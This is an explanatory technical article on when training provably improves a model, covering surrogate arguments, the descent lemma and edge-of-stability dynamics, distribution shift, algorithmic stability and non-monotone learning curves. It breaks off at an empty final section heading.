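# Guarantees that training improves a model, and how far they hold when the data change

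## What does it mean for training to improve an objective at every step?

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve a numerical objective. For some training procedures, there is a proof that no update makes the objective worse. This property is called monotone improvement. Such proofs exist for gradient descent, the standard way of fitting neural networks, for some methods of learning from a growing set of examples, and for some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its own actions. Related theory concerns the conditions under which models converge when their owners repeatedly retrain them on new data.

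All of these proofs have conditions, most commonly that the data keep coming from the same source in the same proportions. This often stops being true after a model is deployed. For example, a clinic's patients change from one winter to the next, and a bank's customers learn what its software looks for. How much of a guarantee still holds then depends on exactly what it covered.

### Losses and returns

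A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is on one case. For example, a model that decides from a patient's symptoms whether the patient has flu could have a loss of 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The training loss is the average loss over the examples used to fit the model, so 6 mistakes on 200 past patients give a training loss of 0.03. The expected loss, which statisticians also call risk, is the average over fresh cases from a stated distribution, such as everyone who might visit the clinic in an ordinary season. If 10 per cent of these people have flu, and the model misses 20 per cent of the flu cases and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the others, its expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.065.

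A model has an expected loss only on a particular distribution of cases, D. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) writes D as a subscript on the expected loss. Nobody can compute this loss exactly, because nobody has all the cases, but a test on examples kept out of training gives an estimate.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, a reward is a number that the system receives after acting, and the return is the expected total reward from following a policy. Often each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of a factor of 0.99, which makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

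A language model is a policy too. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In training on mathematics or programming, the model commonly receives a reward only at the end, which is 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the model's return is then its probability of getting a problem right.

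### Steps, examples and versions

"Training never makes it worse" can refer to three different sequences.

"Every step" can mean every update within a single training run. The data stay fixed while the parameters change, and the claim is that the training loss (or, in reinforcement learning, the return) gets no worse from one update to the next.

Improvement can also be measured as the training set grows, by comparing the model a learner produces from n examples with the one it produces when retrained from scratch on n + 1. Loog and colleagues call a learner monotone at n if its expected loss, averaged over all possible training sets, does not rise when one more example is added. In *Making Learners (More) Monotone*, Viering, Mey and Loog (2019) warn against confusing this "learning curve" with the "training curve" of a single run.

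The steps can also be successive deployed versions of a product. Version 5 may differ from version 4 in its data, code and architecture, and users want to know whether it works better for them.

None of these implies the others. If the flu model trains until it has memorised all 200 records, its training loss falls from 0.03 to 0, but its expected loss may well rise. A version with a lower expected loss can still misdiagnose patients whom its predecessor got right. Viering and colleagues also point out that a learner which always returns the same fixed model is perfectly monotone but mostly useless.

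### How strong the guarantee is

In the strongest form of guarantee, every update leaves the objective at least as good as before. *A general class of surrogate functions for stable and efficient reinforcement learning* (Vaswani, Bachem and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for policies, assuming exact gradients and small enough updates. Nearly all practical algorithms instead estimate their steps from random samples. The result then weakens to improvement on average over the samples, and an unlucky sample can make the policy worse.

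A guarantee that holds on average over many runs gives little reassurance to someone with only one, so Viering and colleagues aim for a guarantee that holds for a single run with high probability. Their procedure adopts a new model only if a statistical test on fresh data finds it significantly better than the current one, and the test wrongly accepts a model that is no better with probability at most α. Over n rounds, the whole run is monotone with probability at least (1 − α)ⁿ. With α at 0.05, this bound is 95 per cent for one round, about 13 per cent for 40 rounds and about 0.05 per cent for 150. The bound describes the worst case, in which no candidate is better than the current model. In their experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, fewer than 1 per cent of the decisions made the model worse. Raising the bound to 95 per cent over 40 rounds would require an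 α of about 0.0013. But a test that strict needs a lot of data to approve any new model, and in their experiments with small test sets and a small α, the procedure got stuck on an old one.

A guarantee can also allow some slack. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) deals with policies that are, with probability 1 − δ, at most ζ worse than a baseline, which allows both slack and a chance of failure. The slack doesn't accumulate if the baseline is fixed, but it adds up if each version serves as the baseline for the next. Fifty versions that may each lose 0.01 may together lose 0.5.

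### The surrogate argument

Most proofs of monotone improvement over training steps share one argument. The true objective J is hard to evaluate anywhere except at the present model, because a different policy would need new data and a different parameter setting would need a new computation. So the algorithm works with a surrogate L, a function that it can compute from what it already has. Two properties are enough. The surrogate must nowhere exceed the objective, and it must equal the objective at the present model. If the algorithm then finds a new model at which the surrogate is no lower than before,

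J(new) ≥ L(new) ≥ L(present) = J(present).

The first inequality holds because L is never greater than J, the second because of how the algorithm chose the new model, and the final equality because L and J are equal at the current model.

A one-dimensional case shows it at work. Let the objective be J(x) = cos x, which has a peak of height 1 at x = 0, and let the present model sit at x = 1, where J is 0.540 and the slope is −0.841. For the surrogate take the parabola

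L(x) = 0.540 − 0.841(x − 1) − ½(x − 1)².

It has the same height and slope as the cosine at x = 1, and it bends downward at least as sharply as the cosine does anywhere, so it never rises above the cosine.

| x | Surrogate L(x) | Objective cos x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (present model) | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 0.6 | 0.797 | 0.825 |
| 0.159 (peak of L) | 0.894 | 0.987 |
| −0.9 | 0.334 | 0.622 |

Moving to the peak of the parabola raises the objective from 0.540 to 0.987, more than the surrogate guarantees. Stopping halfway, at 0.6, also improves the objective, which is useful because real algorithms seldom maximise a surrogate fully. At −0.9, in the last row, the surrogate is lower than at the start but the objective is higher, so a fall in the surrogate doesn't imply a fall in the objective. Fitting a new parabola at 0.159 and moving to its peak brings the next step within a thousandth of the objective's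 maximum.

Replacing the ½ with ⅛ flattens the parabola. It still touches the cosine at x = 1 with the same slope, but it no longer stays below it. Its peak, at x = −2.37, has a height of 1.96, which is above the cosine's maximum of 1. Moving there raises the surrogate from 0.540 to 1.96 but lowers the objective from 0.540 to −0.714. Nearly all the work in a proof of this type is showing that the surrogate curves enough to stay below the objective. For gradient descent, this requirement limits the step size, the factor that multiplies the gradient in each update.

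For a loss, the directions are reversed, so the surrogate lies above the objective and the algorithm lowers the surrogate. *MM Algorithms for Geometric and Signomial Programming* (2010) gives the chain of inequalities in that form. The idea is much older than modern neural networks and has many applications. *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (2025) lists robust regression, survival analysis and the EM algorithm (a standard method for fitting models with unobserved variables) among them.

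The argument is valid, but in machine learning J is an average over a particular distribution. If the distribution changes, the inequalities still hold for the old J but may not hold for the average over the new distribution.

### When the distribution changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it is used on later. The usual classification starts from the two ways to factor the joint probability of an input x and a label y, as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which factor changes.

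In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. Pedestrians should still be labelled as pedestrians, though the images differ in brightness and contrast from those used in training.

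In label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains that diagnosis is the typical case, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of flu patients at the clinic from 10 to 40 per cent. The unchanged model still misses 20 per cent of flu cases and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of other patients, but its expected loss rises from 0.065 to 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11.

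Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, so that the same input now calls for a different label. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates local from world news. When the classifier is moved to a newspaper in another city, the same article changes category. Concept shift can damage a guarantee more than the other kinds of shift can. In the extreme case, where every label in a yes-or-no task flips, a model with an error rate of 0.1 on the old distribution has an error rate of 0.9 on the new one, and each proven improvement on the old data makes the model worse on the new data.

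This classification is not always clear-cut. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift is undefined when some inputs occur under only one of the two distributions. If the training data contain no night images, the training distribution does not determine their labels, so there is no definite answer to how much the labelling has changed. Chen and Xia instead match training inputs with nearby deployment inputs and compare the labels across the matched pairs.

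Shifts can have different causes. Sometimes the world changes by itself, as with the epidemic. In reinforcement learning, the learner's own updates are enough to cause a shift, because each policy leads to its own distribution over states. A robot that learns to turn left starts seeing the rooms on the left, and a language model that changes how it opens an answer must continue from different openings. Sometimes people respond to the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, describe bank customers who change their payment patterns because a model scores them. People can also cause a shift without trying to game the model. In another of the paper's examples, a navigation system recommends the fastest route, and so many drivers take it that traffic jams and the route becomes slow.

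Total variation distance measures the size of a shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. For a list of possible outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. If a language model gave three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before an update and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 afterwards, the distance is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1.

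In the epidemic, the total variation distance is 0.3. For any loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss can change by at most this distance, and here it changed by only 0.045, so the bound can be very pessimistic. The distance also doesn't reflect how similar the inputs are. If no daytime image could also occur at night, the distance between day and night images is 1, the same as between street scenes and chest X-rays. The bound is then vacuous, meaning that it doesn't rule out any outcome. Chen and Xia instead measure the shift in inputs by optimal transport, which depends on how far probability has to move, so it reflects that some distributions are closer than others.

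### Four meanings of "stability"

The conditions in these proofs often go by the name of stability, and the word means different things in different fields.

| Field | What "stable" means there |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The step size is small relative to the curvature of the loss |
| Statistical learning | Swapping one training example barely changes the learner's output |
| Reinforcement learning | The new policy stays close to the one that produced the data |
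| Repeated retraining | Retraining settles at a fixed point, a model that comes back unchanged |

In reinforcement learning, the trust region is the set of policies close enough for the surrogate to be reliable. Total variation distance is one way to measure this closeness. The fixed point in the last row comes from *Performative Prediction* (2020), which calls a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. The condition for reaching this point resembles the one for gradient descent. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard results require the model's effect on the data to be small relative to the curvature of the loss.

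## When does a gradient step lower the training loss?

Gradient descent changes all of a model's parameters at once, in the direction in which the training loss falls fastest. If w is the list of parameters, f(w) the training loss, and g the gradient (the list of slopes of f, one for each parameter), then the update is

w_new = w − ηg,

where η is the step size. The gradient only describes the loss right at w. Further along, the loss may curve upwards, and too long a step can end at a higher loss than it started from.

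### The descent lemma

Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. With many parameters it differs from one direction to another, and the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, gives its value in each. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the sharpness, which is the greatest curvature in any direction. Suppose that the curvature is nowhere greater than β. Then for any change d in the parameters, the loss lies on or below a parabola:

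f(w + d) ≤ f(w) + g·d + (β/2)‖d‖².

Here g·d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖d‖² is the squared length of d. The parabola is a surrogate of the kind described in the previous section, in the version for losses. A gradient step has d = −ηg, so the middle term becomes −η‖g‖² and the last becomes (β/2)η²‖g‖². Together they give

f(w_new) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖².

By the descent lemma, if the learning rate η is below 2/β, where β is the limit on curvature, the loss falls at every step until the gradient g is zero. Classical proofs of convergence rely on this lemma (Regis and Chewi, 2026, *Rod Flow*). The guaranteed fall is largest at η = 1/β, where it is ‖g‖²/(2β). The limit on curvature only has to hold along the line from the old parameters to the new ones.

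For example, the function f(x) = 50x² has a curvature of 100 everywhere, so the threshold for η is 0.02. Its gradient is 100x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 100η.

| Step size | x is multiplied by | Loss is multiplied by | Loss after 10 steps, from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 6.1 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 0.81 | 6.1 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 1.21 | 336 |

With a step size of 0.019, each step overshoots the minimum and lands on the other side, slightly closer than before. With a step size of 0.021, each step lands slightly further away, and the loss grows without limit.

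When a model has several parameters, the direction of greatest curvature limits the step size for all of them. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quadratic with curvatures of 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 converges in both directions. A step size of 0.11 still converges in the flatter direction, but it multiplies the error in the steeper direction by −1.2 at each step, so the run diverges.

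### Noisy gradients

When training estimates the gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training examples, the estimate is g + ξ, where the error ξ is zero on average and has an average squared length of σ². Putting d = −η(g + ξ) into the parabola and averaging over samples leaves the middle term at −η‖g‖², because the errors cancel out. They don't cancel in the last term, since the average of ‖g + ξ‖² is ‖g‖² + σ². Therefore

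average of f(w_new) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖² + (β/2)η²σ².

This guarantees a fall on average only if

‖g‖² > βησ² / (2 − βη).

With a curvature of 100, the squared gradient has to exceed σ² for a step size of 0.01, but only σ²/19 for a step size of 0.001. For the quadratic above, the bound is exact, and the loss equals the squared gradient divided by 200. So the loss falls on average only while it is above σ²/200 for the larger step size, or σ²/3800 for the smaller one. Below that threshold, it rises on average. Smaller steps lower the threshold but slow progress. Larger mini-batches also lower it, because doubling the number of independently drawn examples halves σ².

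### Neural networks break the condition

For a neural network, nobody knows β in advance, and the sharpness changes during training. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues measured the sharpness while training networks by full-batch gradient descent. Because this method computes the exact gradient from all training examples at every step, gradient noise could not explain any rise in the loss.

While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended strongly to rise, a pattern called progressive sharpening. One of the networks tested had two hidden layers and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The step size η was 0.01, so the threshold 2/η was 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, farther each time. At first the swings were too small to matter and the loss kept falling, but after about 215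 steps the loss spiked.

On a quadratic, the run would have diverged. Here the sharpness stayed at about 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over long stretches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the "edge of stability" and found it across a range of architectures and tasks. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began rising again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300, which is good evidence that the larger step size had kept it from rising.

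A small enough step size restores the guarantee but slows training considerably. When a standard image network called VGG was trained with steps so small that training was practically continuous, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping 2/η above that peak would require a step size η below 0.0009. In a smaller network, training took 3,700 steps at a stable step size and 1,000 at a larger one. The researchers who ran these experiments judged stable step sizes too small for any reasonable use with standard networks on CIFAR-10.

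Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness typically drops at the end of training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a very wide range of step sizes, for 200,000 steps each. At the lowest step sizes, the sharpness fell during training, but the loss hardly improved. At intermediate step sizes, the sharpness rose and the loss dropped much faster. At the highest step sizes, the sharpness settled at a level inversely proportional to the step size, as expected at the edge of stability.

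### Why training does not diverge

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier with the same basic architecture as a language model. It was trained on part of CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss and a step size of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the threshold of 200 at around step 2,900. The parameters then oscillated more and more widely along the sharpest direction, until the loss began to rise. The sharpness then dropped quickly to below 200, the oscillation died down, and the sharpness started to climb again.

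The descent lemma can't explain the drop, because it treats curvature as a constant. The explanation, which Cohen, Damian and colleagues credit to earlier work by Damian and others, lies in how the curvature itself changes. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the sharpest direction, S the sharpness and x the present displacement along u. The gradient at the displaced point is then approximately

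gradient at w̄ + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest. The term xSu changes sign whenever x does, and it drives the parameters back and forth. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the centre, because it depends on x². Since the update subtracts the gradient, each step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness. Doubling the width of the oscillation makes this effect four times as strong.

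A loss with two parameters is enough to produce the feedback:

f(x, y) = ½(200 + y)x² − 50y, with η = 0.01.

The curvature in the x direction is 200 + y. The term −50y makes the loss fall as y grows, which causes the progressive sharpening. One step multiplies x by −(1 + 0.01y) and adds 0.5 − 0.005x² to y. While x swings between about 2 and −2, y rises by about 0.48 per step. Once y is positive, the curvature is above 200 and the swings widen. When x swings between about 20 and −20, y falls by about 1.5 per step, and after y drops below zero the swings narrow again. The swings and the curvature stay constant if x alternates between 10 and −10 and the curvature is exactly 200.

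In the Vision Transformer, a second eigenvalue of the Hessian reached 200 at around step 3,600, and the parameters then oscillated in two directions at once. When parameters oscillate in several directions, their motion is often chaotic, and nobody can predict in detail when the loss will rise.

### A smoothed loss that does fall

Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore describe the average path and leave out the individual swings. Averaged over an oscillation, the term xSu vanishes, because x is positive as often as it is negative. The sharpness term remains, with x² replaced by its average, v. The smoothed parameters then follow a differential equation, the central flow:

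dw/dt = −η(g + ½v∇S).

Averaging alone doesn't determine v, so they match experiments by choosing the only value that keeps the sharpness from rising above 2/η. With one direction at the threshold, this amounts to removing from g the part that would change the sharpness. The parameters then move along −p, where p is the part that remains, and the loss along the central flow changes at the rate −η g·p = −η‖p‖². This is never positive, so the loss never rises. They prove the same for any number of oscillating directions. Because ‖p‖ is at most ‖g‖, the loss also falls no faster than it would if the parameters followed the full gradient.

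This is a form of monotone improvement, but it applies only to the smoothed parameters. The actual parameters oscillate up the sides of the valley, so their average loss is higher by the total variance of the oscillations divided by the step size η. With a step size of 0.01, a variance of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the loss. In practice, the loss along the central flow resembles that of a model whose parameters are a moving average over recent steps, or of a model trained with a step size that is reduced at the end.

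The proof starts from the central flow, whose link to real training is informal. The derivation assumes that the oscillations are fast compared with everything else, and it drops higher-order terms. The support for the link is empirical. In the Vision Transformer run, the real parameters stayed close to the central flow, and the flow correctly predicted the variance of the oscillations. Plain gradient flow, which ignores the oscillations, drifted far from them. The central flow matches real training less well at larger step sizes. Large spikes in the loss and neglected higher-order terms also cause errors, and both problems were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error. This weakness is important because cross-entropy is the standard loss for pretraining language models.

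Other models of the edge of stability keep more detail than the central flow. *Rod Flow* follows the midpoint of two consecutive parameter settings and the distance between them. In Regis and Chewi's tests it was more accurate than the central flow on a convolutional network and less accurate on a Transformer, but they started it only after the turbulent first phase at the edge had ended. *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles in shrinking waves, where the central flow gives a flat line.

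Fully rigorous proofs of convergence at the edge cover much simpler cases. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves that gradient descent can start with a sharpness slightly above 2/η and converge to a point where the sharpness is just below 2/η. The result covers a version of cross-entropy, but the model has two parameters and the loss depends only on their product.

### Where the threshold comes from

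The self-stabilising feedback shows why the sharpness stays near 2/η once it is there. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, asks why it should get there from an arbitrary start. He begins with an exact formula for the change in loss in one step d of full-batch gradient descent:

f(w_new) − f(w) = −(‖d‖²/2η)(2 − ηr).

Here r is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The loss falls if and only if r is below 2/η, whereas the descent lemma gives only a sufficient condition. However, r is known only after the step.

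Adding up the formula over a whole run shows that the average of r, with longer steps counting for more, equals

2/η − 2 × (total fall in loss) / (sum of squared step lengths).

Suppose η is 0.01 and the loss starts at 2 and can't go below 0. Once the squared step lengths add up to 0.1, the average curvature along the steps must be at least 160, and once they add up to 1, it must be at least 196. So the average curvature has to approach the threshold unless the steps shrink fast enough to keep the sum small.

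The formula alone doesn't determine which of these will happen in a given network. As Litman acknowledges, it also doesn't predict how long the curvature stays near 2/η or how fast the loss falls there. His theorems require a smooth loss, which excludes networks with ReLU, a common activation function that has a kink at zero. Researchers still don't fully understand why real networks sharpen, and Regis and Chewi list it as unexplained.

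### Mini-batches and other optimisers

The sharpness settles at a lower level with mini-batches than with the full batch. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a threshold of 200. A fully connected network levelled off at 207.8 with the full batch and at 190.8 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were 202 and 131. They explain that noise adds to the oscillation along the sharpest direction, which pushes the sharpness down, so the upward and downward pressures on the sharpness balance at a lower level.

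The theory predicts that the gap below the full-batch level is proportional to the noise variance along that direction, and therefore inversely proportional to the batch size. In the experiments, the gap shrank somewhat faster, as the batch size to the power −1.27. The derivation assumes that the shape of the loss stays constant for a while and that only one direction is unstable. The predicted size of the gap also depends heavily on a quantity that is hard to measure, so the experiments mainly support the prediction of how the gap scales with batch size.

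A sharpness below 2/η therefore doesn't show that the descent lemma applies to mini-batch training again. Each mini-batch has its own loss surface, and it is the curvature of a mini-batch's loss along its own gradient, averaged over mini-batches, that settles at 2/η. An oscillating loss doesn't prove that training is at the edge either. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that mini-batch training can oscillate for other reasons, and the noise floor derived above is one of them.

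The threshold also depends on the optimiser. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous update, changes it. With a step size of 0.01 and a momentum parameter of 0.9, formulas from Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give a threshold of 380 for classical (Polyak) momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum.

For some methods, ordinary sharpness is the wrong measure. Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, study optimisers that measure the length of a step differently, for example by the largest change in any single parameter. One of these, spectral descent, is the basis of Muon, a popular optimiser for neural networks. The paper defines a generalised sharpness that uses each method's own measure of length. On CIFAR-10, this generalised sharpness settled near 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness stayed far below. The experiments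 used full batches, and the proof of divergence above 2/η covers only special starting points.

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, rescales the update for each parameter separately. In May 2026, *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* still described the theory of Adam as underdeveloped. By November 2026, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* had tested flow models on six optimisers, including Adam and its variant AdamW. In all this work, the loss can still rise from one step to the next.

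### When the training data change

Both the gradient and the curvature are averages over the training examples, so new data can change either. For example, if a model with one parameter w predicts wx from an input x, and the loss is ½(wx − y)², the curvature is the average of x². If that average is 100, a step size of 0.019 reduces the excess over the minimum loss by 19 per cent per step, as in the table above. If new inputs are 10 per cent larger, the curvature rises to 121 and the threshold falls to about 0.0165. The same step size then increases the excess by 69 per cent per step.

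If only the labels change, the curvature of this model stays at 100 and the step size remains safe for the new data. But the minimum moves, and a step towards the new one can raise the loss on the old data. Suppose that g is the gradient on the old data and h the gradient on the new. Putting d = −ηh into the parabola for the old loss shows that a step on the new data is sure to lower the old loss if

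g·h > (βη/2)‖h‖².

If g·h is negative, the two gradients conflict, and any sufficiently small step on the new data raises the old loss.

Litman also compares two full-batch runs that start from the same parameters but use different datasets. At every step, the curvature rescales the existing gap between them, and the difference between the two gradients adds to it. If all curvatures lie between 0 and 2/η, the rescaling can't widen the gap. With a step size of 0.01 and a gradient difference of length 0.1 at each step, the runs are then at most 1 apart after 1,000 steps. But a neural network's loss usually has negative curvature in some directions, and the gap can grow exponentially in those directions.

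At the edge of stability, a network's sharpness on the old data is already close to 2/η, so new data with slightly greater curvature can immediately push the sharpness above that threshold. The feedback may bring it down again, but it works through oscillations that can raise the loss first.

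## Does more training data always make a model better?

The descent lemma concerns the loss on examples the model has already seen, but users care about the expected loss on new ones. Connecting the two requires a further assumption, which for now is that all examples come independently from one fixed distribution.

### From training loss to expected loss

A procedure that memorises its training examples lowers the training loss without learning anything useful. It can't memorise much if no single example has much influence on the result. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) uses a precise version of this idea called uniform stability. A learning procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one example, the losses of the two resulting models on any given case differ by at most ε. For a procedure that makes random choices, the definition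 compares average losses.

For an ε-stable procedure, the average training loss and the average expected loss differ by at most ε. To prove this, suppose the flu clinic replaces patient 17 in its training set with a new patient and retrains. Stability means that the loss on the original patient 17 changes by at most ε. The retrained model has not seen that patient, so on average the loss on a patient in the training set is within ε of the loss on an unseen one.

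Now compare two procedures that are both ε-stable. The expected loss of the worse one is at least its training loss minus ε, and that of the better one is at most its training loss plus ε. Therefore, on average over training sets,

expected gain ≥ training gain − 2ε.

If ε is 0.01, a fall in training loss from 0.20 to 0.15 guarantees that expected loss falls by at least 0.03. If ε is 0.03, the bound is −0.01, so improvement is not guaranteed.

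The two procedures can be the same training run stopped at two different times. Hardt and colleagues bound ε for stochastic gradient descent, in the version that computes each step from one randomly chosen example. They assume that the loss on every example is convex (it never curves downwards in any direction), with curvature at most β and slope at most L. If no step size exceeds 2/β, then with n training examples

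ε ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes).

The limit on the step size η is the same as in the descent lemma, but here it keeps two runs close together when their training sets differ in one example. When the runs draw an example that both sets contain, a step this small can't push their parameters further apart. When they draw the example that differs, which happens with probability 1/n, the gap grows by at most 2ηL. After T steps, the average gap is at most 2ηLT/n, and multiplying by the slope L gives the bound.

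With L = 1, η = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, ε is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.1 after five. Continuing from one pass to five is therefore guaranteed to lower the expected loss on average only if the training loss falls by more than 0.12. A larger training set doesn't improve this bound if the step size and the number of passes stay the same, because the number of steps then grows in proportion to n.

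The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so a single step can multiply the gap by up to 1 + ηβ. Hardt and colleagues still obtain a bound, because a run usually takes many steps before it reaches the one example that differs. If the step size shrinks during training, the steps are already small by then. Under this result, the number of steps can grow only slightly faster than the number of examples.

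They also conjectured that momentum might speed up training but worsen results on fresh data. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, show that this harm is limited for smooth convex losses. They use a weaker definition of stability, based on the average distance between the two models' parameters, and don't need a limit on the slope. Momentum worsens their stability bound by a constant factor of order 1/(1 − m)^(3/2), where m is the momentum parameter. That is about 32 for m = 0.9 and 1,000 for m = 0.99, so the guarantee still holds but can become very loose.

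Uniform stability doesn't depend on where the data come from, because its definition covers all possible training sets. But swapping a training patient for a fresh one requires the two to be interchangeable, so the result only covers expected loss on the distribution the training set came from.

### Learning curves that rise

Theoretical bounds on expected loss usually fall as the training set grows, but the loss itself can rise while staying below the bound. A learner is monotone at a given sample size if one more example doesn't raise its expected loss on average. Loog and colleagues define two stronger versions of this property. A learner is weakly monotone if, from some sample size N onwards, the property holds for every distribution on a given set of possible cases, and globally monotone if it holds from the first example.

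Some simple learners pass the strongest test. When a learner estimates the mean of bounded data by the sample average, its expected squared error exceeds the minimum by the variance divided by the number of examples, n, so the error falls with every added example. But linear models without an intercept fail even the weak version of the test when they minimise squared error, absolute error or the hinge loss (the loss used in support vector machines). For every n, there is a distribution on which one more example makes the model worse on average.

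In one of the paper's examples, the correct output is always 1. The input x is 0.1 in 90 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest. The model predicts wx, and its loss is the absolute error. A slope w of 1 gets the rare cases right and is off by 0.9 on the common ones, so its expected loss is 0.81. A slope of 10 gets the common cases right and is off by 9 on the rare ones, so its expected loss is 0.9.

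The learner picks the slope with the smallest total error on its training set, or the smaller slope if there is a tie. One rare case outweighs up to ten common ones, so the learner needs only one rare case to pick the better slope when it has 11 examples, but two when it has 12.

| Training examples | Rare cases needed | Chance of picking the better slope | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 69% | 0.838 |
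| 12 | 2 | 34% | 0.869 |
| 22 | 2 | 66% | 0.841 |
| 23 | 3 | 41% | 0.863 |

The expected loss falls as the training set grows from 12 examples to 22 and then jumps again, so the learning curve is sawtooth-shaped. Regularisation, which penalises large parameters, doesn't reliably help. In another of the paper's examples, with squared error, it made a monotone curve non-monotone.

Li, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework*, are more optimistic. They prove that an upper bound on a classifier's error falls steadily as data are added if the set of possible models is finite or not too complex, and they infer that fitting the training data is monotone in these cases. In their three experiments, the average error did fall along with the bound. But the inference is weak, because the bound can fall even when the error itself rises. The regression learner above has only two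 slopes to choose from, and it still gets worse at the twelfth example.

Researchers already knew of two other kinds of failure, called peaking and dipping. In peaking, the error rises to a maximum and then falls again. For linear classifiers this happens when the number of examples is about equal to the number of input dimensions. The model then has just enough parameters to fit every example exactly, including the noise, and those parameters often need extreme values. In dipping, the error reaches its minimum at some finite training set size and never gets that low again, even with unlimited data. This happens when the best rule lies outside the set of possible models and the learner minimises a different loss from the one used to judge it. The regression example involves neither problem, because its model has one parameter and training and evaluation use the same loss.

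### How often it happens

In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves on 265 tabular classification datasets. They trained each learner on sets that began with 16 examples and grew by about 9 per cent at a time, and repeated this with 25 different splits of the data. For each curve, they found the two training sizes between which the average error rose most, then used a paired t-test to check whether the rise was significant.

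Picking the largest rise out of many makes a false alarm likely, so the 5 per cent significance level was divided by the number of pairs of training-set sizes. A curve with 50 sizes has 1,225 pairs, so its largest rise must be significant at about the 0.00004 level. A test this strict probably misses many small rises.

When the input features were not rescaled, 14.4 per cent of the curves were "ill-behaved". This figure includes curves that always fall but are not convex, meaning that they do not show steadily diminishing returns. Non-monotone curves made up 10.4 per cent of the total. Dipping, where the error was higher at the largest available training size than at a smaller one, occurred in 7.8 per cent, and peaking occurred in 4.7 per cent. With more data, the error might fall again in some of the curves that dipped.

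The rates differed widely between learners:

| Learner | Ill-behaved curves (non-monotone or non-convex) |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Ridge classifier | 17.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

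For the neural network, some of these cases were sudden improvements, and some peaks came from an interaction between the batch size and the size of the training set. Standardising the features largely removed the network's problems, but scaling made little difference for most learners. Yan and colleagues used default settings throughout, so they don't know how many of the failures would remain after tuning. Their results also provide little evidence about large neural networks trained on text or images.

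### Wrappers that restore monotonicity

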